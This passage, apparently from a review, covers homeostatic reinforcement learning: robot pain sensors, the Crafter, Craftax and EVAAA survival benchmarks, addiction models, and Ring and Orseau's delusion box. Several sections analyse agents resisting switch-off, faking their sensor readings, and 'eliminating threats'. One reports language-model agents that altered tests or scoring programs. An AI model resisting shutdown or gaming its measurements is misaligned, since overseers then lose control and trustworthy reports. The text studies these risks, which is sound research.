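These designs mainly protect the robot's body. Kuehn and Haddadin's robot gives up its task when continuing might make the damage worse. Maass's care robot protects its joints to stay in service longer. People benefit when a robot backs away from contact, but the signal measures pressure on the robot, not injury to the person. A robot arm holding a knife could cut somebody without its skin registering anything.

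A harmless switch-off produces no pressure, heat or repeated contact, so it does not trigger Kuehn and Haddadin's reflexes. Some ways of switching a robot off could still cause a response. If the button were on one of Babayeva's pads, pressing it hard enough could make the arm pull away, as it would from any other touch. If somebody cut power to the Hong Kong skin while the controller was still running, the skin would stop sending its all-clear signal. The controller would register damage and trigger an alert, but the robot would not pull away.

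When a robot's reward includes a penalty, its incentive to avoid being switched off depends on whether it expects positive or negative rewards, as with other reward learners. A walking robot would lose by being switched off while its other rewards exceeded its penalties, but it would gain if rough ground made the penalties exceed them. Most walking policies get no information about an approaching switch-off, so they cannot act on this incentive. Maass's ceiling also gives an agent no reason to resist being switched off, because an inactive agent produces no wear signal. The agent would lose only the output it could still have produced.

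### Asada's argument about empathy

The roboticist Minoru Asada has proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a robot's own pain could lead it to care about harm to others. In *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (2019), he imagines a robot that first learns from its own painful contacts. A mechanism modeled on mirror neurons would then connect the sight of somebody else's injury with the robot's own pain signal. Mirror neurons are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do so. Asada expects empathy, and later morality, to develop from this connection.

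A robot like this would have many examples of harmful events to learn from, but they would all come from a body unlike a human's. A metal gripper can hold a pan that would burn a hand and withstand a blow that would break a finger. A robot that judged people's pain by its own limits would often be too rough with them.

Recognizing pain also doesn't give a robot a reason to relieve it. A designer could supply one by subtracting 1 from the reward for each unit of pain that the robot observes in a person. The robot could then increase its reward by helping the person, but also by turning its camera away. A designer who includes other people's pain in the reward also doesn't need to give the robot any pain of its own.

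Asada's hypothesis also concerns conscious minds, and none of the signals in these robots shows that they feel anything. Candia-Rivera argues that motivation engineered into a machine remains metaphorical and involves no genuine concern. The same objection applies to the soft "feeling machines" proposed by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio. But if Asada is right, a robot capable of empathy would also be capable of suffering, and its designers would have to hurt it to train it.

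City University of Hong Kong says its robotic skin sets a standard for "empathetic" robotics. In one demonstration, the skin on a robot's arm controlled a robotic face, changing its expression according to the pressure on the arm. Such a face may lead people to feel empathy for the robot, but it does not make the robot empathetic.

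## Survival games with food, water and health meters

Training a robot by letting it break down is expensive, so researchers whose experiments require agents to starve thousands of times use video games. A survival game gives the player a body that runs down, usually shown as meters for health, food and water. The player has to keep the meters up while doing whatever else the game offers. Such games also serve as *benchmarks*, standard tasks for comparing learning methods. In the popular benchmark Crafter, agents earn most of their reward by exploring and building, and must stay alive to keep doing so. In EVAAA, a newer benchmark, all of the reward comes from the state of the agent's body.

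### Crafter's meters and its reward

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes and caves. The agent sees a small image of the nine by seven squares around it, with its meters and inventory underneath, so it has to learn to read its hunger level from the image.

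The agent has four meters: health, food, water and rest. The last three fall with time. The agent restores them by eating cows or fruit it has grown, by drinking from a lake, and by sleeping where monsters can't reach it. When food, water or rest reaches zero, the agent starts to lose health. Attacks by zombies and skeletons also reduce health. Health recovers only while the agent is not hungry, thirsty or sleepy. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. At night the agent sees less and zombies are more common, so sleeping on open grass is dangerous.

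The reward at each step is

r = (achievements unlocked for the first time in this episode) + 0.1 × (change in health)

Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, defeating a zombie, or making an iron pickaxe. Health has a maximum of 9 points, and each point gained or lost changes the reward by 0.1. Before discounting, these changes cancel over a lifetime, as the intermediate drives do in Keramati and Gutkin's sum, leaving only the difference between the first and last health values. An agent that starts with 9 points and dies therefore loses 0.9 reward from health in total, however often it gets hurt and recovers. Hafner adds no further penalty for dying because losing health already lowers the reward.

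Dying by itself therefore loses the agent slightly less reward than one achievement earns. If the only achievement the agent could still reach were in a cave where it was certain to die, it would earn more reward by going in.

Eating has almost no reward of its own. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating its first cow, hungry or not, and no direct reward for eating more cows, even if it is starving. Later meals increase the agent's reward only by preserving its health and keeping it alive to unlock more achievements. Some achievements, such as eating home-grown fruit, require surviving for a long time. A sapling bears fruit hundreds of steps after the agent plants it, and at a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. Human experts ate home-grown fruit in only 8 of 100 games.

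### A high score and a short life

Hafner ranks agents by a score that differs from the reward. If sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score is

S = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + ln(1 + s₂) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) / 22] − 1

Because the score uses logarithms, an agent gains more from occasionally succeeding at a new task than from improving at one it already does well. For example, raising the share of episodes in which it collects a diamond from 0 to 1 percent increases the score more than raising the share in which it collects wood from 90 to 95 percent.

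The formula has no term for how long the agent lives. An agent that unlocks the same 11 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the others scores 9.05. Another agent dies before unlocking any achievements in nine episodes out of ten but unlocks all 22 in the tenth. It scores 10, although it averages 2.2 achievements per episode and the first agent averages 11.

The original results show a milder version of this. Hafner trained every method for a million steps. DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and plans inside it, scored 10.0, the highest of any program. It ate a cow in 17 percent of its training episodes and a home-grown fruit in 0.1 percent, so it ate nothing in more than four episodes out of five. Rainbow, which learns the value of each action without such a model, ate a cow in 26 percent of its episodes but scored only 4.3. The human experts scored 50.5 and ate a cow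 in 89 percent of their games.

The achievement for waking up after sleep does not reliably show that an agent can find a safe place to sleep, since a program that pressed buttons at random unlocked it in 94 percent of episodes, compared with 73 percent for the experts.

With 50 times as much practice, DreamerV2 took much better care of itself. It hid in caves at night, and sometimes dug its own and closed the entrance with stones. It learned to block arrows with stones, and sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters, and ate the fruit. Hafner does not report how often these behaviors occurred, and did not separately test what the agent did when a particular meter was low. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) argues that comparing reward curves is not enough to understand how complex agents behave. It applies methods from neuroscience and animal behavior research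 to agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated world with predators and patches of food that run out.

Crafter also has a version without rewards, for agents that seek novelty or try to learn about their surroundings. In many earlier games, such an agent could stay alive by doing nothing, a form of the dark-room problem, but in Crafter it would starve. The two curious agents that Hafner tested drank in about half of their episodes, compared with 9 percent for random play. Hafner describes one of them as foraging to survive longer, but it ate a cow in only 0.7 percent of episodes, compared with 0.4 percent for random play.

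Death also affects these curious agents differently, because their estimates of future reward include the next episode instead of stopping when the agent dies. An agent that dies restarts with full meters on a new map, so dying may not reduce a novelty-seeking agent's expected reward very much.

Researchers still use Crafter to study curiosity. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in the game. People who progressed further in exploring also tended to visit more varied states and to have more empowerment, the kind of control over the future that Ringstrom's agent tries to increase. The variety of states rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment kept rising. A dead player controls nothing, so an agent that sought empowerment would have a stronger reason to maintain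 its meters than Crafter's own reward gives it.

### Craftax and its dungeons

The low scores of 2021 were largely due to too little training. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter in which both the game and the learning program run on a graphics chip, about 250 times faster than the original. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method used to train Kanagawa and Doya's prey, had earned 4.2 of a possible 22 in Hafner's tests. In Craftax-Classic, it earned about 90 percent of the maximum after a billion steps, which took 51 minutes.

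Matthews and colleagues therefore built a harder game, Craftax. It has 9 floors connected by ladders, 19 kinds of creature instead of 3, and 65 achievements. Descending is dangerous, but the agent earns an experience point each time it reaches a new floor. It can use the point to increase its dexterity, which lets it go longer without food, water and sleep. One of the designers needed about five hours to play a perfect game. In 2024, PPO and several methods that reward curiosity made little progress in a billion steps, the equivalent of more than six years of continuous human play.

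Early versions of Craftax gave a reward of 1 for every achievement, as Crafter does. Agents usually died soon after entering the first dungeon, and they learned to avoid it. Matthews and colleagues responded by dividing the achievements into four classes worth 1, 3, 5 and 8. They kept the reward of 0.1 for each point of health gained and the matching penalty for each point lost.

The change makes death worth risking. Suppose an agent with 9 points of health can either stay on the surface and safely unlock one more achievement, worth 1, or go down to the dungeon, unlock one achievement there and be killed. Losing its health subtracts 0.9 from its reward. If the dungeon achievement is also worth 1, going down earns 0.1 in total, so the agent stays on the surface. If it is worth 3, going down earns 2.1, so the agent goes down. The designers wanted to test exploration, so they found the first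 agent too cautious. The old rewards would be better for testing self-preservation.

### Internal state as a context for decisions

EVAAA belongs to a research program that treats the agent's internal condition as the main source of its goals. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, by Lee, Oh and colleagues including Friston (2023), sets out the theory, called interoceptive AI. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on August 26, 2026, according to AlphaGalileo.

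Standard reinforcement learning puts the battery in the environment along with the furniture. The framework keeps it outside the learning algorithm but separates it from the furniture. Internal states, such as body temperature, get their own rules of change. External states, such as air temperature, can affect them only through a boundary, such as the skin. In Friston's notation, with I for internal, E for external and B for boundary, this means

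p(s) = p(sᴵ | sᴮ) · p(sᴱ | sᴮ) · p(sᴮ)

Once the state of the boundary is known, the outside world gives no further information about the inside. For example, if a robot's core temperature depends only on how warm its casing is, it makes no difference whether sunlight or a heater warmed the casing.

The designer then bases the reward on the internal states, as Keramati and Gutkin did. The framework adds a second use for those states, as context. An agent moved to an unfamiliar building loses its landmarks, but a low water level still means what it meant before. Lee and colleagues call the internal state a "universal and valuable context" because it is available everywhere and is directly relevant to reward. They also suggest letting it adjust how the agent learns and explores. For example, an agent might stick to a known food source when hungry and explore when well fed. They cite robots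 with artificial hormones that tolerate a larger energy deficit when energy is plentiful.

They expect this to help with a second problem, in which a learner overwrites old knowledge as it learns new things. A thirsty animal stops looking for food without forgetting where the food is, because its thirst changes which knowledge it uses. An artificial agent might likewise switch goals without retraining.

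The researchers' example of a useful application is harder to fit to the theory. A planetary rover might pause its work when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, so that it can later complete its mission. Its battery charge therefore has instrumental value. But if the rover's whole reward came from its internal state, it would earn nothing for the mission and have no reason to resume work once it had cooled down and recharged. The designer would have to add a reward for the mission and decide how much overheating to accept for a rock sample. The researchers acknowledge that how to balance internal needs and human goals is an open question, and they say that regulating an internal state is not evidence of consciousness.

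### EVAAA's world and its tests

*EVAAA* (Lee et al., 2025) implements part of this theory in a three-dimensional world. Its agent has four essential variables: satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue damage. The episode ends if any of them leaves its viable range. The agent can move forward, turn left or right, eat, or do nothing. It receives the four internal values, a small color image, and signals for smell, nearby temperature and collisions.

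The reward is the fall in drive, as defined by Keramati and Gutkin, where drive is the sum of the squared deviations from the set points. This settles trade-offs between needs without a separate rule for each. Suppose a piece of food would reduce a hunger deficit from 0.6 to 0.3, but the agent would get hurt reaching it. The meal lowers the drive by 0.27, so an uninjured agent gains by accepting up to 0.52 of damage. If its deficit were only 0.3 and the meal removed it completely, the drive would fall by 0.09 and the most damage worth accepting would be 0.3. If the hungrier agent already had damage of 0.5, it would gain by accepting only up to another 0.22.

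Training has four levels. On the first, agents look for food and water in open fields. The second adds bonfires, rocks and bushes, along with landmarks that show where resources are. The third has walls, and in its harder version, level 3-2, food appears in only one region, chosen at random for each episode. The fourth has a predator that patrols, chases and attacks, and a day-night cycle that affects visibility, temperature and the predator's activity.

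After training, agents face seven new tasks. In one, the agent must choose whichever of two resources it needs more, much as in Spier and McFarland's two-resource problem. In another, getting a resource risks physical damage. Others test whether the agent can avoid collisions, find its way in a Y-shaped maze, plan for several needs, or change its goal when its internal state suddenly shifts.

The researchers trained three standard algorithms and asked eight people to do the same tasks. DQN, which estimates the value of each action, learned the easiest level faster than DreamerV3, the successor to the program that Hafner tested. But DQN and PPO survived only on that level. DreamerV3 survived longest on every level, probably because it has a memory and a model of its world, which help when the agent can see only what is in front of it. All three did better on the difficult levels if they had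 trained on easier ones first, although performance fell sharply after level 3-2.

People succeeded almost every time on the unfamiliar tasks. All three algorithms did much worse, though DreamerV3 was again the best of them. Harder training did not reliably help it, even on simple tasks such as choosing between food and water. These results fit poorly with the idea that internal state provides a context that carries over from place to place. DreamerV3 had the same four readings, with the same meanings, in the tests as in training, but it often failed to act on them. The algorithms did not include the proposed adjustments to learning and exploration, so the framework's more ambitious claims remain untested.

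In another experiment, agents trained without the four internal readings failed completely, as did agents without vision. The readings are necessary under this reward because the value of a meal depends on how hungry the agent is, and the agent can't tell how hungry it is without them.

### Agents that restarted the game

Some agents that had trained on level 3-2 ended their own episodes in the Y-maze. Food on that level can be far from where an agent starts, and the agents had learned to reset the episode when they couldn't find any.

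For an agent that can die, the form of the reward affects whether dying early is the better policy. EVAAA also gives a second form of the reward, a penalty equal to the agent's distance from its set points at each step. Suppose a lost agent receives a penalty of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99. Its total discounted penalty is about 43 if it starves over 200 steps, but only about 9 if it ends the episode within 20 steps, so it does better by dying early. If the reward is instead the fall in drive, the agent would usually do better to survive longer, because discounting makes a later loss smaller. It might still gain by dying early if its other needs were also getting worse.

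A researcher who counted only steps survived would conclude that these agents were poor foragers, even though some of them may have been quite good at maximizing their reward.

### What survival is for in each game

None of these games gives a reward for survival itself. EVAAA rewards agents for keeping their bodies near set points, which usually accompanies survival. In Crafter and Craftax, agents need to survive to earn other rewards, and changes in health add a small reward or penalty. In Crafter without rewards, death only ends the episode. The table shows that researchers can measure something different from what they reward.

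| Game | What earns reward | What researchers measure | What dying costs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAAA | Moving internal variables toward their set points | Steps survived in training, then success on new tasks | Further recovery, or nothing if the reward is a distance penalty |
| Crafter | New achievements and regained health | How often the agent unlocks each achievement | Up to 0.9, and the achievements still to come |
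| Craftax | The same, with harder achievements worth up to 8 | Total reward | Its remaining health, and the achievements still to come |
| Crafter without rewards | Nothing in the game; the learning program rewards curiosity | How often the agent unlocks each achievement | A return to the start, in a new world |

A designer who wants agents to be as careful as animals has to make the penalty for death large compared with every other reward or penalty. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with reinforcement-learning agents in a maze with a predator. The mice assessed the risk and avoided it, while the agents readily risked death for small gains in efficiency. Taking such risks can be the correct choice under some reward functions. If the penalty is 0.01 for each step and 1 for getting caught, a shortcut that saves five steps is worth taking when the risk of capture is below 5 percent.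 The researchers added two mechanisms to encourage caution, and the agents then behaved more like the mice.

Making survival more important can create a different problem when an agent works for somebody. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies agents that repeatedly choose among uncertain options and must avoid running out of resources. The pressure to survive can make them more or less willing to take risks than the people they work for would like.

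For example, suppose an agent needs 3 units of money tonight to keep running, and its owner wants the highest average earnings. If the agent has 2 units, it will take a job that pays 1 for certain over a gamble with a 50 percent chance of paying 3, although the gamble pays 1.5 on average. If it has only 1 unit, the safe job would leave it short, so it will take a gamble with a 30 percent chance of paying 3, although the gamble pays only 0.9 on average. The owner would have chosen the other option both times. The study proposes ways to reduce both tendencies.

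### No one at the off switch

Crafter, Craftax and EVAAA have predators, hunger and cold, but no person who can switch the agent off. Crafter's nearest equivalent is its 10,000-step limit, which ends the episode whatever condition the agent is in. The agent can't delay this ending or see how many steps are left, so researchers can't use the limit to test whether the agent would try to delay a shutdown.

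Crafter's rewards suggest how much reward an agent would lose by being switched off, assuming this ends the episode without reducing its health. An agent with full health and all 22 achievements would lose nothing, because it has no more reward to gain. If its health were down to 3, it would lose the 0.6 it could still get by regaining 6 points. An agent with ten achievements left would lose as much as 10, which is more than the penalty for losing all of its health to monsters.

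A Crafter agent could learn to stop people from switching it off without understanding what the off switch does. DreamerV2 learned to close the entrance of its cave with stones because zombies came across the grass at night. If people also came across the grass to switch it off, and did so often enough during training, it could learn to shut them out too.

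## Addiction and false readings of the internal state

EVAAA gives each agent the exact values of its four essential variables. Animals and real robots have to sense or estimate theirs. Yoshida and colleagues point out that organisms can't regulate themselves without reasonably accurate estimates. When an estimate is wrong, the reward can rise while the body's condition gets worse.

### A sweetener that delivers nothing

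Digestion takes time, but dopamine neurons, the brain cells that many neuroscientists believe carry the signal for reward learning, respond as soon as an animal gets unexpected food. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that an animal predicts a meal's effect from its taste and smell, and that this prediction determines the reward. If H is the internal state, K the meal's real effect and K̂ the predicted effect, the reward is

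r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

while the body actually moves to H + K. Keramati and Gutkin's proof that maximizing reward keeps the body stable therefore holds, they write, only if K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Suppose the drive is the square of the deficit, the agent's deficit is 10, and the agent expects 5 units of energy from a sweetener that supplies none. The predicted drop in drive is from 100 to 25, so the agent receives a reward of 75, the same as for a real meal of 5 units. A second real meal would earn only 25, because the first has halved the deficit. After the sweetener the deficit is still 10, so the next mouthful earns another 75. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the two real meals are worth 97.5 in total and an endless supply of sweetener is worth 750, so an agent that plans ahead would choose the sweetener over the food.

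The proof fails here because it requires each drop in drive to start where the previous one ended. The sweetener gives the agent a reward for a drop from 100 to 25, but the next drop starts from 100 again.

The problem gets worse as the agent gets hungrier. A mouthful of sweetener brings a reward of 10d − 25 at a deficit of d, so an agent with a deficit of 20 receives 175. Burning another unit of energy at that point would subtract only 41. The sweetener is therefore most rewarding just before the agent starves. Keramati and Gutkin use this kind of overestimate to explain why animals want saccharin, which has no calories.

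An unbiased estimate may not be enough either. If a meal of 5 units tastes like 10 units half the time and like nothing the other half, the estimate is right on average, but the curved drive that makes the agent avoid gambles would also make it undervalue the food.

### Water by mouth and by tube

A body can also receive something it needs without registering any reward. Keramati and Gutkin's main evidence is a 1969 experiment by McFarland, the zoologist who later studied self-sufficient robots. He trained thirsty birds to peck a green key for water, then disconnected it and gave them a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount through a tube into the stomach for the other.

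Both groups gradually stopped using the green key. The birds that could drink switched to the yellow key and slowed down as their thirst eased. The birds with the tube never switched to the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well. In another test, McFarland delivered part of the water by each route, and the birds stopped when they had received enough in total.

Keramati and Gutkin reproduced both results by setting the predicted effect of water through the tube to zero while letting the water change the internal state as usual. When half of each portion came through the tube, the simulated agent learned to expect half a portion, pecked more slowly, and took the same total.

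The experiment separates what an animal learns to seek from what satisfies it, but it doesn't show that animals judge a meal's value only by taste. A reviewer of the 2014 paper pointed to research by de Araujo, who had developed the idea that dopamine cells sense metabolism directly. An animal with such a sense could learn to value food it never tasted.

### Correcting the estimate

An animal might also correct its predictions from experience. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) added a rule that moves the estimate K̂ a fraction of the way toward the real effect K after each drink. With a fraction of 0.1, ten mouthfuls of the empty sweetener would reduce the estimate from 5 units to about 1.7, and thirty would reduce it to 0.2.

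The simulated rats were short of sodium. Lithium chloride tastes like table salt to a rat but does nothing for a sodium deficit. When lithium was the only drink, the estimate fell almost to zero and the agents mostly stopped drinking it. When the agents could choose between sodium and lithium, the estimate settled at about half the true value of sodium, because it was tied to the taste and both drinks tasted the same. These agents drank more and took longer to reach their set point than agents choosing between sodium and potassium, which tastes different.

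Duriez and colleagues fitted the model to real rats' preferences between the drinks, but the estimates are predictions that nobody has measured in rats. The simulated rats could correct their estimates only because they had a second, accurate measurement to compare with the taste, which was the true change in their sodium level. If their sodium sensor had also responded to lithium, they could not have made the correction.

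### Overeating and the editors' objection

*eLife* initially rejected the 2014 paper. The journal's editors noted that people and many animals do things that harm their bodies, such as overeating and taking drugs, and asked whether this undermined the theory's basic assumptions. Keramati and Gutkin replied by adding a simulation of overeating to the paper and said they were preparing separate work on drugs.

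The simulation adds a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

When the drive is the square of the deviation, a bonus of T for eating a portion of K units has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If a portion supplies 5 units and the bonus is 20, the agent eats as if its set point were 2 units higher. An agent with the original set point and an internal reading 2 units too low would eat the same way, so someone watching could not tell whether the set point or the reading was wrong.

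In the simulation, agents that started 50 units below their set point returned to it on ordinary food. Agents given tasty food of the same nutritional value went past the set point and stayed above it.

This reply shows that the theory can accommodate overeating, but with a bonus unrelated to the body's needs. The editors' objection still applies to the stronger claim that reward is only the reduction of drive. The bonus does lead to a testable prediction that equally tasty food should cause less overshoot if each portion is more nutritious.

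### A set point that rises with use

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) developed the work on drugs into a model of cocaine addiction in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*. They propose that each dose quickly raises an internal variable, which then falls as the body clears the drug. They think the variable reflects the effects of dopamine in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward. A dose is rewarding if it brings the variable closer to its set point. Unlike the sweetener, cocaine changes the variable that determines the reward, but the change no longer means that the rest of the body has benefited.

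Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and the set point falls back slowly when the animal goes without the drug. In the simulations it starts at 100 and can rise to 200. A higher set point makes the same dose more rewarding. If the variable is at 95 and the drive is the squared distance from the set point, a dose that adds 5 units gives a reward of 25 when the set point is 100 and 125 when it is 110. Because the body clears a roughly constant fraction of the drug per minute, holding the variable at 200 also takes about twice as much cocaine as holding it at 100.

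This explains a well-known result in rats. Rats that could press a lever for cocaine for one hour a day kept their intake low and steady, while those with six hours a day kept increasing theirs until it was 200 percent greater. In the model, the set point recovers in 23 hours without the drug but not in 18. With three hours of access a day, it only just recovers. Experiments with rats have also found a minimum session length below which intake doesn't escalate.

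The model also reproduces how rats respond to punishment. When experimenters paired cocaine with electric shocks, both groups of rats cut back sharply. After the shocks stopped, the rats accustomed to six-hour sessions soon returned to their old intake, while the others stayed well below theirs for at least three more sessions. In the model, the long-session agents have a larger deficit, so an occasional press is worthwhile despite the expected shock. They therefore discover that the shocks have ended, while many of the other agents never try pressing and so don't find out.

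To explain relapse, Keramati and colleagues assume that an agent learns the lever's effect separately in two states, drug-free and under the influence of cocaine. If the lever stops working, a drug-free agent learns to stop pressing it. A cocaine injection from the experimenter then returns the agent to the drugged state, in which it still expects the lever to work, so it starts pressing again. After ten days of such injections, the simulated agent had learned that the lever didn't work in either state, but its set point was still high. The model predicts that if the lever started working again, intake would return to its escalated level within one six-hour session.

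### Tests and rival explanations

Data from rats supported two of the model's predictions. The first was that an animal with a higher set point would respond to smaller doses and reach a higher maximum rate of use, and data from 17 rats showed this relationship. The second concerned a cut in dose from 1 milligram to 0.125 halfway through a two-hour session. The model's agent waits for the usual interval, finds that the new dose is too small, and presses rapidly until it reaches its set point. In 21 rats, the first two intervals after the cut were shorter than later ones. Earlier homeostatic models, in which the animal takes a dose whenever its level falls below a threshold, predicted no such burst. These results support the idea that rats regulate around a target, but they are less direct evidence that the target moves.

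*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (Redish, 2004) explains addiction without a set point. In ordinary reward learning, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, so the signal fades as the reward becomes predictable. In Redish's model, the drug also causes a burst of dopamine that learning can't cancel. If the burst always adds 2 to the signal and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of taking the drug rises by 0.2 with each use, however much reward the animal already expects.

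Keramati and colleagues object to explanations based on habit, because a habit doesn't adjust to the animal's current state. A habitual agent would keep pressing after it had passed its set point, and then wait too long before starting again. Rats space their doses regularly, even after their intake has escalated. This regularity is a good reason to think that rats respond to their internal level, though a drug could also distort learned values.

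The homeostatic model is weakest at explaining the first dose. Under the model, an animal already at its set point would find cocaine unrewarding, so an animal that starts taking it must already have a deficit. Most laboratory rats readily learn to take cocaine, and Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages leave them understimulated. In the Rat Park experiment, rats in a large, varied colony drank much less morphine than rats living alone. But researchers can't objectively measure the supposed deficit except through drug taking itself, so this part of the explanation is hard to test.

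Keramati and colleagues present the model as describing vulnerable individuals, not everyone who tries cocaine. This fits the observation in *The transition to compulsion in addiction* (Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt, 2020) that only a small proportion of people who repeatedly use addictive substances become compulsive users. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* raises the broader concern that current models may not match addiction as people experience it.

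A robot with an adjustable set point could have a similar problem. Suppose each recharge raised the robot's target charge level, and its reward counted the recharge but not the rise in the target. The robot would be rewarded for closing a gap that recharging kept reopening. Drive reduction normally gives an agent little reason to resist being switched off once it has reached its set point, but this robot would still have a reason, because it could always get more reward by recharging again.

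### The delusion box

Unlike a rat pressing a lever, a capable artificial agent might be able to alter its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011) study this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using idealized agents similar to AIXI. They give each agent a *delusion box*, a program that can replace any observation with another before the agent receives it. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it at any time.

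An agent that maximizes reward will set the box to show the highest possible reward, 1, at every step, even if it isn't certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it could earn without using it if the box does exist. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least p per step, while ignoring it gives at most p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds when r̄ is 0.5.

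An agent with a goal will use the box to fake the observations that would show it had succeeded. Ring and Orseau halve the value of the goal for each step of delay. If achieving the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes three, the agent will choose to fake it if it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of working. An agent that wants to predict its observations will use the box to feed itself a predictable sequence, much like what it would observe in a dark room.

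Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But a designer who wanted a charged battery or a delivered parcel could not give the agent that goal, since it values only what it learns. Hibbard also cautions in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

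The agents so far cannot die. Ring and Orseau next put each agent's code in the environment, where something could change or delete it. They also introduce a survival agent, which receives a reward of 1 at every step when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise. This agent normally does not use the box, because false observations would not help it detect threats to its code. It also can't fake its survival, since in this setup the agent's record of its code does not pass through the box. The survival agent may become very cautious. If it comes to believe that an action deletes its code for one step, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed.

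The reward-maximizing agent behaves much like the survival agent, because once the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau argue that under simplified conditions the two agents' best policies are identical. The reward-maximizing agent can fake its reward and still receive true information about its surroundings, so it can watch for threats, such as a person trying to switch it off. The agents that pursue goals or predictions have to replace their other observations too, which leaves them blind to threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

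Real agents have begun to take similar shortcuts. In evaluations during 2025 and 2026, some language-model agents altered the tests or scoring programs for their tasks instead of doing the work. These agents had no internal state to regulate, but they too changed the measurement rather than what it was supposed to measure.

### Dying with a full meter

A homeostatic agent's reward determines whether it would still protect its real body when it has a false reading. The table compares four rewards at γ = 0.9. Without tampering, the agent's drive is 2 now and 1 at every later step, and its battery stays half full. With tampering, its sensors show a drive of 0 and a full battery from the next step on. The figures follow from the reward definitions and assume that the agent receives no further reward after it dies.

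| Reward at each step | True reading | Reading faked as perfect | Lost by dying after the fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fall in drive | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Cost equal to the drive reached | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraction of charge left | +5 | +10 | 10 |
| Alive bonus of 1 | +10 | +10 | 10 |

An agent rewarded for a fall in drive gains 2 when it fakes the reading and nothing afterward. It has no reason to fake a new deficit and relieve it again, because the loss from the first step would cancel the gain from the second, just as with a real deficit. With its meter reading full, it also has no reward to gain by recharging and none to lose by running out, so it would die even if it could work out that its real battery was almost empty. The same is true of an agent that is penalized for its drive.

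The agent rewarded for charge would still have 10 to lose. If it had some other way of knowing its real charge, it would fake the gauge and then keep the battery charged so that it continued to be rewarded for the false reading, much like Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer. If the gauge were its only source of information, its battery would run flat without warning. An alive bonus removes the incentive to tamper with the gauge.

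A battery gauge that sticks at full would have the same effect as one the robot had learned to tamper with, so the problem doesn't require a clever agent. Researchers who evaluate such robots therefore need to record the true battery level separately from the reading the robot receives.

### Rewarding the state instead of the reading

Hibbard's remedy is to base an agent's values on its model of the world instead of its observations. Suppose a robot with 20 percent charge can either drive to its dock or rewire its gauge. Both plans produce a reading of 100 percent, and rewiring is quicker. But the model predicts that the robot's actual charge will be 100 percent after docking and will keep falling after the rewiring. If the robot scores plans by predicted charge, it will go to the dock.

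The robot then depends on the accuracy of its model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes this but argues that an agent with a bad model will run into simpler trouble anyway, as would a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a robot has to learn its model from sensors, and the most informative sensor for battery charge is the gauge. If the gauge has always read too high, the model will overestimate the charge too. The robot could check the gauge against other evidence, such as how far it has driven since it last docked or how quickly its motors slow down. This kind of correction worked for Duriez and colleagues' simulated rats but, for the robot as for the rats, it fails if every sensor makes the same mistake.

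## Language-model agents that can run out of energy

A language-model agent is already trained when an experiment begins. Its core is a neural network that first learned to predict text and then, partly through reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and finish tasks. At each step, the agent reads a description of its situation and writes an action, which a program carries out. Researchers can place the agent in a world where it can starve, but give it no reward for staying alive. The network usually doesn't change during the experiment, so the agent's only information about death comes from its instructions and its earlier training.

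### Eight models on a grid

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a 30-by-30 grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. Agents die when they run out of energy. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and producing an offspring uses 150. A piece of food supplies 50. Agents can also give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take theirs.

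The researchers didn't give the agents a goal or tell them to survive, but the instructions did state the rule about death. At every step, each agent saw its energy, its descendants, a list of its attackers, and its age in "steps survived", much like the status screen of a survival game. It also had to describe its thoughts and feelings before acting.

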